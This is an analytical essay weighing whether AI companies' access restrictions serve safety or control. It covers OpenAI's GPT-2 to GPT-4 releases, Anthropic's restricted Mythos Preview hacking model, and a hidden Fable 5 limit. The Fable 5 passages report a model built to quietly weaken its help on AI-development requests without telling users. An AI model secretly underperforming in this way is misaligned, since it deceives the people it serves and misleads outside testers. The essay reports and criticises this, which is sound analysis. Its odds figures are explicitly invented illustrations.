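| Feature | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-3 API, 2020 | Microsoft licence, 2020 | GPT-4 secrecy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope that fits the hazard | Mostly | Partly | No | Poorly |
| Disclosure to those affected | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only Microsoft called it exclusive | Yes |
| Exit condition | Review at six months, then a conditional plan | Only an aim to broaden access | None announced | None |
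| Published criteria | For each release, not for choosing partners | Questions for each application | None | None |
| Outside review | Four partners, no veto | A few academics | None announced | Promised, without a date |
| Self-application | No | No | No | No |
| Independent holders | More than five groups with replicas | None through the API | Microsoft only | None added |

GPT-4 scores poorly on scope because the secrecy did little to stop subscribers from using the model to cause harm. It mostly hindered people who wanted to build or study such a model. That can also be defended on safety grounds, since a rival who knew how GPT-4 was built could make a version without safeguards, but Sutskever saw this as mainly a future danger.

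Two rows are the same in every case, because OpenAI disclosed every restriction and never announced a limit on its own use, even of GPT-2. The exit condition and outside review vary most, and both are weaker after 2019. OpenAI's move from publishing research to selling products could explain most of these differences, so together they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent differences would be.

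GPT-2's restriction was the best run of the four, but its column also benefits from hindsight. An outsider who filled it in during the first week would have marked it lower. OpenAI had openly admitted the restriction and set a date for discussing it, but it did not add a staged plan, partners or a list of factors until three months later.

### What the founders' emails add

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company for abandoning its founding mission. In reply, OpenAI (2024) published a private email that Sutskever had sent him in January 2016, weeks after the company launched. Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He thought it was fine not to share the science as long as everyone benefited from the results, and Musk answered "Yup".

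The main text of OpenAI's post cut the quotation short. Sutskever went on to say that sharing everything was the right strategy for the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* concluded from the full wording that the company's openness was "mostly a recruiting tactic". That is a fair reading of why Sutskever favoured openness at first, but his reason for ending it later was safety. Replying to a critic who feared a sudden leap in AI, he accepted that if safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one.

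The email shows that three years before GPT-2, when OpenAI had nothing to sell, its leaders already expected it to become less open. Sutskever also made the safety argument in private, where it could not win over the public. Both facts make it unlikely that the company invented the argument later to protect its products. But the email does not show that safety drove the decisions of 2020 and 2023, and Sutskever's remarks about GPT-4 suggest otherwise. A sincere plan to become less open for safety can also be convenient for people who later want to do so for profit. OpenAI also chose which emails to publish while defending itself in court.

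The lawsuit has since made many more documents public, including emails, photographs and corporate records from the 2026 trial, which The Verge collected in *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Some of the emails show the founders' early views. In November 2015 Sam Altman, now the chief executive, proposed bylaws under which the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, objected to a plan for a for-profit company because it could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over human-level AI. The founders were worried enough about people seeking control of AI to suspect one another of it. But that dispute was about who would run the company, not who could use its models, and all these emails predate GPT-2.

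### Whether the first episode predicted the later ones

An outsider who concluded in November 2019 that OpenAI restricts its models for safety and releases them once the danger proves small would have expected a timetable for releasing GPT-3's weights. OpenAI never gave one. The company stayed candid about its restrictions, kept looking for misuse and greatly expanded ordinary use. But unlike with GPT-2, it did not commit to a review or release the weights at the end of one.

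A loss of sincerity is only one possible explanation for OpenAI's change in approach. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were far more capable than GPT-2, so even a company that cared only about safety might have restricted access to them more. They were also far more valuable. GPT-2 was not a commercial product, while GPT-3 brought in revenue and gave OpenAI something to license to Microsoft. OpenAI had adopted the careful procedure of 2019 for one release, and nothing required it to do the same for later models with more at stake.

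When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it quoted its charter, which predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing". OpenAI did publish less, as predicted, but according to its chief scientist, the main reason in 2023 was competition rather than safety.

Access did not shrink steadily, either. OpenAI released the weights of Whisper, which transcribes speech, and CLIP, which matches images with text. Early in 2025, Altman admitted that the company had been on the "wrong side of history" over open-sourcing and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead (Fortune, 2025). Later that year, OpenAI released open-weight language models but kept its flagship models closed. Competition had become a reason to release models, although Sutskever had given it as the main reason for secrecy in 2023.

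## Claude Mythos Preview: a model limited to selected organisations

OpenAI withheld GPT-2 over harms it could only guess at. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview seven years later, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, according to the company. The blogger thezvi draws the same contrast in *Claude Mythos*, and expects that letting anyone with a credit card use the model would have caused chaos. Outsiders judging Anthropic's motives also have evidence besides the company's word, because other organisations tested the model and a rival faced a similar decision within a week.

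### What Anthropic found and what it decided

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill at writing and reasoning about code. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. In tests it found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) and wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, gives examples. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

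Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026), a technical report published the same day, that it had decided against general release because attackers could use the same skills. It instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that allowed only cybersecurity work. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules on catastrophic risk. It had concluded that those risks remained low, and thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release.

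No rule written in advance required Anthropic to withhold the model or specified when to end the restriction. That made the decision harder for outsiders to check, because they had no rule to compare it with, only the company's judgement that this much hacking ability was too dangerous to sell to everyone.

The access programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 unnamed organisations, which it described only as builders or maintainers of critical software infrastructure. Maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate programme, but the announcement offered hospitals and small security firms no similar way to apply. Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in free use. It monitored their requests for signs of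 misuse but did not block any, so that defenders could use the model fully.

Anthropic's promises about wider access were looser. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, but its "eventual goal" was to let its users work with models of that class once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It would try those safeguards on a less capable model first. It promised a public report within 90 days and delivered it after 45. It also suggested that an independent body might be best placed to run such work in the medium term.

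Anthropic also wrote that the new hacking abilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Alongside its argument about harm, the company thus openly stated that it wanted an advantage for these countries. The restriction can still be safety-led if Anthropic would have imposed it without that aim.

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in sectors such as power, water and health care. This time it gave a criterion, explaining in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet security requirements, which Anthropic did not specify.

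### How dangerous the model was

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran its own trials, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first of its two kinds of test uses isolated puzzles in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

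The second test is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated corporate network, called The Last Ones, and estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of a full takeover. Mythos Preview had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

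No defenders watched the simulated network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial site. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

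In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find. It treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, though Anthropic had advertised them together. For exploitation, it combined about 15 sets of tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics had seen no gap between Mythos and OpenAI's later model GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributed this partly to testers using an early version of Mythos, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

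The evidence that Mythos was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This does not reproduce Anthropic's result, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unaided in a large program and then building an attack on it. The results from curl, a heavily audited software library, are stronger evidence against a large improvement. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better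 than the earlier tools.

The model also overrated the severity of what it found. Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. The security company VulnCheck has also questioned Claude's severity scores. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and objected that Anthropic would not release the details.

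On balance, the hazard was real, mostly because Mythos could turn flaws into working attacks. Public models could already find many flaws but could rarely exploit them, and a general release would have given anyone that ability. The same evidence suggests that defenders outside Glasswing lost less than they may have feared, since they could search their own code with public models. They mainly lacked Mythos's ability to prove a flaw real by exploiting it, which saves a lot of human checking.

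With the hazard this high, the restriction alone moves the earlier invented estimate of control-seeking only from 5% to 5.3%.

### OpenAI's larger circle

A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes an access programme that the company began in February and was expanding to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Applicants prove their identity, and those who offer further proof that they are defenders can ask for higher tiers. OpenAI wanted to use objective criteria and to automate the checks over time. It did not think it practical or appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", which is close to what Anthropic had done by selecting the organisations that could use Mythos Preview.

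Comparing the two decisions is the nearest AI equivalent to comparing two drugs for the same illness. Both companies considered their models' hacking ability dangerous and said they were restricting access to help defenders. If the models had been equally dangerous, the difference in how widely the companies gave access would need another explanation, such as Anthropic being more cautious or liking exclusivity more.

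The two releases were not equivalent, and they differed less in breadth than it seems. The thousands of defenders were joining OpenAI's programme as a whole, but only its highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI was starting with a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and did not say how many. GPT-5.4 was also weaker than Mythos. When AISI ran it on The Last Ones, it did no better than Opus 4.6 and much worse than Mythos, although AISI published no result for the Cyber version. OpenAI already sold GPT-5.4 to the public and was deciding whose requests to refuse less often, while Anthropic was deciding whether anyone outside the company should have Mythos.

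Suppose, again with invented figures, that among companies restricting a dangerous model, half of the safety-led ones and 90% of the control-seeking ones would admit a group as small as Anthropic's. Access this narrow then raises the estimated probability of control-seeking from 5.3% to about 9%. If the model is dangerous enough that 80% of safety-led companies would keep the group that small, the estimate rises only to about 6%.

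GPT-5.5 is a closer match to Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, as the first version of Mythos had. The newer version finished it in six, but with so few attempts, two equally good models would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Mythos Preview is still clearly ahead on Epoch AI's broader index. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and offered a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, through what it calls an "identity and trust-based framework". Sceptics of Anthropic's warnings pointed out that no cyber catastrophe followed.

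That outcome does not prove that Anthropic was too cautious, since OpenAI's safeguards may have stopped attacks that would otherwise have happened. In May Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards for a model like Mythos, and honest developers can disagree about how good a filter has to be. But the comparison does show that Anthropic had other options. OpenAI, whose model was slightly less capable, chose to rely on filters and identity checks, so the danger alone did not require Anthropic to limit access to about 50 organisations.

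### Computing capacity, copying and publicity

Anthropic may also have had ordinary commercial reasons to hold the model back. It was expensive to use, with participants due to pay $25 for each million tokens they sent and $125 for each million they received once their free credits ran out. When the company released a successor in June at less than half that price, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned of very high demand and said that ordinary subscriptions would include the model for only two weeks, then lose it until there was enough capacity to restore it. Capacity was therefore probably tight in April too. A company short of computing capacity can charge more or cap each customer's use. A shortage would have made the restriction less costly for Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why the company would forbid a bank that already had access from using the model for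 anything except security, or give away $100 million worth of scarce computing.

A wish to prevent copying would better explain why the group is small. Rivals can train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, and in June Anthropic said it had caught large-scale attempts to do this to Claude. Selling only to known organisations, and monitoring them, makes such copying much harder. But Anthropic did not give this reason in April, and its first partners included Google and Microsoft, which develop their own AI models. A company concerned mainly with copying would be unlikely to start with them. This motive is also hard to separate from safety, because a copy of Mythos without safeguards would be as dangerous as the original.

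Schneier explains Glasswing as publicity. He called it "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. A company that wants attention has reason to exaggerate, and the evidence on finding flaws suggests that Anthropic did. But publicity cannot account for the results AISI obtained in its own tests, and it explains the decision to turn away paying customers less well than it explains the fanfare.

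Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* adds that selective access let both companies make money from their most dangerous capabilities while they considered going public. This is the most plausible of the commercial motives, because Anthropic could have restricted the model for safety and also wanted to charge for it.

### The seven features from April to October

On 9 June, 63 days after the first announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general release, with safeguards that pass risky requests to an older model. Glasswing members could move to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the hacking safeguards. Three days later, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both, but the release is still evidence of what the company was willing to give up. In October, it opened three tiers of access to its models' hacking capabilities,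 and security teams could apply for them.

| Feature | Mythos Preview, April | Mythos-class models, by October | GPT-5.4-Cyber, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope that fits the hazard | Poor, since it covered every ability | Better, since the public could use most abilities | Good, since GPT-5.4 stayed on sale |
| Disclosure to those affected | Yes, but without most members' names | Yes for the hacking limits, but not the names of the 150 added in June | Yes |
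| Exit condition | Better safeguards, with no date or test | Met for general use, by Anthropic's own judgement | Only an aim to widen access |
| Published criteria | A one-line description | A fuller description in June, tiers in October | Identity checks and tiers |
| Outside review | Of the hazard, not of admissions | No change announced | None announced |
| Self-application | No | No | None announced |
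| Independent holders | None through the programme | None through the programme, but rivals were closer | None through the programme |

The June release is better evidence of good faith than the end of GPT-2's restriction, which came only after other groups had caught up. A week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic expected other companies to need another six to 12 months to produce models like Mythos. It therefore gave up exclusive access to most of the model's abilities while it still had a lead to protect. It kept back the hacking ability, which matters most for power over others but is also the ability with the strongest safety reasons for restriction.

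One weakness of the exit condition was that Anthropic had never published the standard its safeguards had to meet. On 2 June the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model. On 9 June it declared its own safeguards robust enough. Nobody outside the company could tell whether the safeguards had improved or the standard had dropped. The last test results may have come in that week, and Anthropic described outside testing in support of the change.

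Outside review has a similar gap, because it covered the model's dangers but not the company's decisions about access. AISI, the evaluation group METR and other testers examined the model, and AISI published its results. Nobody outside the company could examine why it had admitted one bank and not another, or overturn a refusal.

Anthropic placed no comparable limit on its own use. It did hold a 24-hour review, its first for any model, before letting staff use the model widely, but this was to make sure the model would not damage the company's systems. Technical staff who answered a survey estimated that, on average, they were about four times as productive with Mythos as they would be without AI. Anthropic thought the model had less than doubled its overall research progress. Even so, this is the kind of internal advantage that worries Davidson and his co-authors, and the public could not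 share it.

Anthropic's handling of the flaws may be better evidence of its motives than any of the seven features. As thezvi notes, Anthropic could in theory have used the exploits itself. Someone seeking power over others would want to stockpile them, because an unknown flaw is useful only until its victim repairs it. By 22 May Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers. No outsider could rule out that it kept others back, but each report helped to destroy a potential weapon, which a company bent on control would be reluctant to give up.

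The earlier invented ratios give a rough sense of scale. The estimate starts at 5.3% in April. The missing criteria double the odds, the missing review of admissions multiplies them by 1.5, and the missing self-application multiplies them by 1.4. Dividing the odds by three because Anthropic disclosed the restriction brings the estimate to about 7%. If a safety-led company was twice as likely as a control-seeking one to make the June release, the estimate falls to just under 4%. The reported flaws would lower it further. Someone who started with a much darker view of AI companies would end with a higher figure, but the details of this case would still have moved their estimate very little until June, and then downwards.

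### The company as arbiter

The charge that Anthropic had become the arbiter of a strategic capability does not depend on its motives. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access to Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was to be the first EU body to get the model, after a wait of almost two months. Anthropic declined to name the 150 new members it admitted, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). It may have had a security reason, since attackers could use a list of members to decide where to look for a way in. But withholding the names also meant that organisations left out could not see whom Anthropic had preferred.

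Anthropic's best answer is that Glasswing's benefits reached well beyond its members, because when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who uses the software is safer. That is true of shared software, but such repairs do little for a city government or a foreign bank with its own ageing code, and those organisations had no say in the arrangement.

The restriction also failed to keep out everyone who was not selected. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum reached the model on the day of the announcement and kept using it. Davidson and his co-authors saw a danger in denying a capability to everyone, because anyone who got it anyway could have it to themselves. These intruders did not, because about 50 organisations were already using the same model for defence. Under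 a stricter lockdown, fewer others would have had the same capability as the intruders.

The Stimson Center, the Washington think tank that accepted a temporary restriction but feared the precedent, mainly complained that resilience should come first, and did not accuse Anthropic of malice. It argued that money and attention spent on keeping people away from models can't go toward repairing the software flaws that make those models dangerous. Mythos is good at finding flaws, but they still have to be fixed, and while Washington was tightening access, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

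Anthropic's own figures support part of this. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up. Many of the reports were recent, and the company thought its count missed some unannounced patches. Still, a head start helps defenders only to the extent that they repair flaws before it ends. If repairs were the bottleneck, admitting thousands more organisations in April would have lengthened the queues for many volunteers, which weakens the case for a wider release as well as the case for a long restriction.

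The precedent is harder to assess. OpenAI's programme of selective access to hacking tools began two months before Anthropic's, but Anthropic added the example of a leading company withholding a whole model from the public and winning a good deal of praise for it. A government institute tested Mythos and published the results within weeks. Another company could cite Mythos to justify restricting its own model without letting anyone check whether the danger exists.

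## Claude Fable 5: hidden limits on AI development work

The general release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 counts in Anthropic's favour, but it came with a restriction that counts against the company. The model was designed to give weaker help with some requests about building advanced AI models, without telling the person asking. Anthropic dropped the secrecy within about two days but kept the restriction.

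### What Anthropic disclosed

Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. Anthropic said in its launch post that whenever a classifier detected distillation or a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead and the user would get a notice.

A fourth limit, on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, appeared only in the 319-page system card. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted the passage the next day in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Its examples were systems for a model's first and largest stage of training, infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would not hand these requests to another model, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

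Anthropic named three ways to weaken the model's help: altering the user's request before it reached the model, fine-tuning a small part of the model, or adding a steering vector. A steering vector is a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity towards or away from some behaviour. The company estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

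The hidden limit applied to people asking for engineering help. A separate safeguard against distillation, visible from the start, was meant to stop people from training models on Fable 5's answers. Some press accounts confused the two. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Apologizes For One of the Guardrails on Its Fable 5 Model* described a guardrail against using Fable 5 to train other models, and reported that it produced faulty results. Anthropic had announced that the hidden limit would make the model's help less effective, not that it would insert errors, although a user would struggle to tell the difference. Anthropic said that early prototypes did make the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, but that it launched a later version.

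The safety reason came from a risk report that Anthropic published in February. The company feared that it was speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The report listed three ways this could happen: rivals could distil Claude, pick up leaked or inferred technical ideas, or benefit from the investment and computing supply that Anthropic's success encourages. In June, Anthropic added a fourth, engineering help from the model itself, because it said recent models could now speed up AI development.

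The February report also said it was not obvious whether faster development raises or lowers the overall risk. Moving faster leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian governments.

In the same passage of the system card, Anthropic pointed out that its terms of service already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. A technical limit would keep Claude from helping the people most willing to break that rule. But the rule applies to every competitor, however careful, while the safety reason applies only to developers with poor safeguards.

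### Two days of protest

Objections began within hours of the release. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026, *Fortune*) reported that the critics included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, joked that the model would now go "a bit dumb" on the AI side of Alzheimer's research. That probably overstated the limit's effect, since medical research rarely involves building a frontier language model. The visible biology filter, which caught most biology requests, was a bigger obstacle to such work.

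An Anthropic spokesperson apologised and told Goldman, "We made the wrong tradeoff." *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the fuller explanation the company gave developers. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard at fewer requests, and it had chosen secrecy to release the model quickly with few false alarms.

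Under the new policy, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8, and the user would be told. Developers whose software called the model directly would get a refusal that stated the reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. The next day, a US government order over a different concern took the model offline.

The restriction itself has lasted, although Willison had wanted Anthropic to abandon this whole category of refusals. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the restriction applies to Fable 5 and to the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2. It still covers training infrastructure and chip design, and now also covers low-level software for certain non-standard chips. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, a newer model than the one that answered them in June. Anthropic plans to consider wider access for researchers in cyberdefence and biology, but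 the page mentions no such plan for people who build AI.

### How the limit scores on the seven features

| Feature | Hidden limit, 9 June | Visible limit, from 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Scope that fits the hazard | Few tasks, but no exception for careful developers | Much the same tasks, probably with more false alarms at first |
| Disclosure to those affected | In the system card only | A notice or a refusal each time |
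| Exit condition | None | None |
| Published criteria | Three examples of tasks | A short list of tasks |
| Outside review | None announced | None announced |
| Self-application | No | No |
| Independent holders | None added, though rivals had their own models | No change |

How much can be inferred about motive from the restriction depends first on the size of the hazard, which is harder to judge here than with hacking. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model, was much less capable than its own engineers, and it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research. Yet it considered the model useful enough to rivals to justify a secret limit. Both judgements can be true, because a tool that cannot replace a leading laboratory's engineers may still help a weaker laboratory catch up. But the hazard is only the help that Fable 5 gives beyond what existing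 models provide, and Anthropic published no estimate of that.

The disclosure is mixed evidence. A company that wanted control might well hide a limit from the people it affects, but it would be less likely than a safety-led company to describe that limit in a public document. Suppose that 10% of safety-led companies and 40% of control-seeking ones would hide such a limit from users, and that 80% of the safety-led companies that hid it would publish a description, compared with 30% of the control-seeking ones. Then 8% of safety-led companies and 12% of control-seeking ones would both hide the limit and publish a description, which makes that combination only 1.5 times as probable under control-seeking. If a customer had discovered a hidden limit that Anthropic had never published, the ratio would have been 14 (28% against 2%).

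Anthropic's disclosure was weaker than it could have been. In the launch post, which most customers would read, Anthropic promised to discuss each new safeguard but left this one out. Few customers would read the 319-page document that disclosed it.

Anthropic may still have kept the limits secret for safety reasons, though it made a poor trade-off. By September, the filter was visible, yet Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* listed AI development among the categories with few false alarms. This supports the company's claim that it mainly needed more time to build a precise visible filter. It also means that Anthropic could have waited, or accepted more false alarms for a few months, instead of misleading its users.

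Anthropic's exemption of itself from the limits is harder to excuse. Jeremy Howard, who had warned in 2023 that restricting AI would concentrate power, proposed the opposite rule in a thread that Willison quoted. The laboratory with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else could. Howard thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one. Still, he had found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. The company was worried about both the overall pace of AI development and developers with weaker safeguards. Exempting itself makes sense for the second worry but not the first, since its own research also adds to the pace. A ratio of 2 seems fairer here than the earlier 1.4 for missing self-application, which was based on the assumption that many companies could honestly consider a capability safe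 in their own hands.

The limit's benefit to Anthropic's market position is weak evidence of a commercial motive by itself, because limiting rivals' work would have that effect whatever the motive. Cases where preventing harm and preventing competition would require different rules are more useful. A company worried about careless developers could offer access to careful ones after a review, as Anthropic has done for cyberdefenders. Anthropic may think it too hard to verify another laboratory's safeguards, but that would be less of a problem with university researchers.

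The wording of the developer guide also suggests that competition was a motive. The guide defines a hacking block by whether the request could enable cyber harm, but it defines an AI development block by "competing AI models" and the company's commercial terms. A technical writer may just have cited the rule that was easiest to state. Even if the wording does reflect the company's motive, it suggests an ordinary wish to hold off competitors more than a plan to gain power over them.

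### Whether the correction counts

A well-meaning company that had made a mistake would be expected to apologize quickly, but so would a company that had been caught and stood to lose more by holding out than by giving in. Many of the critics were customers, and Anthropic had confidentially filed paperwork for a stock market listing just over a week before the release. Anthropic also gave up only the secrecy. It kept its protection against rivals, and the visible filter may at first have blocked more requests than the hidden one.

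If 80% of safety-led companies and 60% of control-seeking ones would have made the same correction, the correction multiplies the odds of control-seeking by 0.75. Removing the limit, or offering access to careful developers, would have been much stronger evidence against control-seeking, because Anthropic would have had to give something up.

After the Mythos evidence, the invented estimate was about 4%. An outsider who cannot judge the hazard multiplies those odds by 1.55 for the restriction, as in the first illustration, then by 1.5 for the partial disclosure and by 2 for the missing self-application. This raises the estimate to about 16%, which the correction lowers to about 13%. If Anthropic had never published the limit, the estimate would have reached 64% before any correction. Accounting for ordinary commercial rivalry would lower all these figures, because rivalry gives companies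 with no interest in wider power a reason to act the same way.

The correction is better evidence that outsiders could influence the company. They won the correction in two days, but only because Anthropic had published the passage that embarrassed it. Another company might conclude that it should not hide limits from its users, or that it should leave hidden limits out of its system cards.

### Sincere beliefs that serve the company

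Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, thinks Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about safety. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he argues that their sincerity makes the company so effective, and also makes it worrying.

Thompson argues that AI companies need direct relationships with users, and data on how those users work, because competitors soon distil their expensive models and offer the results cheaply. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all customers' data for 30 days, even when it had promised a business that it would keep none. It said it needed the data to catch attempts to get round its safeguards, and that it would not train models on it. He suspects that it eventually will, perhaps giving safety as the reason. The hidden limit made the company's best model less useful to its rivals. Thompson sees both a safety argument and a business benefit in each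 policy, and calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world".

Thompson thinks the company's staff believe that only they are concerned enough about the dangers of superintelligence, and that this belief leads them to justify one decision after another. He does not accuse the company of inventing excuses. He compares it to Apple, which has always presented self-serving decisions as good for its users, often correctly. But people can do without a particular phone, and he is much more afraid of such confidence in a company that is trying to build superintelligence.

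The February risk report shows how the belief and the interest can merge. In it, Anthropic argued that staying at the frontier lets it develop practical safety methods and gives it credibility with governments. On that view, anything that keeps the company ahead of its rivals also helps make AI safe, so its employees rarely have to choose between these goals. The report added that Anthropic would not preserve its position "at all costs", but did not specify which costs would be too high.

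If Thompson is right, proof of sincerity would not settle whether Anthropic is seeking control. If a court published internal emails in which Anthropic's leaders discussed the hidden limit purely as a safety measure, that would rule out a cynical pretext. But the leaders could still have wanted power over AI because they sincerely thought the world would be safer if they had it. Even perfect knowledge of their beliefs would not solve this problem of mixed motives. An outsider would learn more from what the company does when safety and its own advantage conflict.

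By that test, Thompson's case is weaker than he makes it sound. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from most paying customers for two months, and it still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development. Both decisions cost it business. Thompson also reads too much into the hidden limit when he takes it as clear proof that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models. The limit covers only a few kinds of engineering request, and a rival could take those to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. But Thompson's argument predicts that Anthropic would avoid sacrifices that help competitors build better AI, and neither the Mythos delay nor the biology advice was one.

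### Lambert and Konwinski

Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, asked why requests about AI research did not go to an older model, as requests about hacking did. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he wrote that he could have respected one consistent policy, but that the hidden exception looked like "market entrenchment". He also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned AI". Anthropic's own risk assessment gives that charge some support. It lists undermining other AI developers' research among the ways a misaligned model could cause harm, and Anthropic did something similar on purpose with the hidden limit.

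Lambert has a stake in the matter because he builds models himself and sees open models as the remedy. He praised the quick reversal but said it did not fully restore trust.

The best reply to him comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a company may legitimately refuse to help competitors build rival products, whether for safety, profit or both. He also defends the secrecy on technical grounds, because notifying users of every blocked request would show evaders exactly what the filter catches, and Anthropic would have to block many more innocent requests to compensate. He says the company was mainly concerned about foreign adversaries, against whom terms of service are almost useless.

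This answers Lambert's question only in part, because attackers can also probe the filters for hacking and biology, yet Anthropic chose to notify users when those filters act and accepted the false alarms. Perhaps it was less willing to inconvenience the many machine learning programmers among its customers. Mowshowitz himself considered the secrecy unacceptable. Users who know that the model may be holding back will distrust any odd answer, so a hidden limit on 0.03% of requests could make people nervous about far more requests than it affects. He would have preferred a visible limit that affected ten times as many requests.

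The secrecy would also have misled outside testers. Even visible switches between models make testing harder. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log, which testers had to search to find out which model had answered. Because the switches were visible, Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, had ended up with Opus 4.8. Under the hidden limit, someone measuring how well Fable 5 could help build AI would have got a score that was too low, with no log to correct it.

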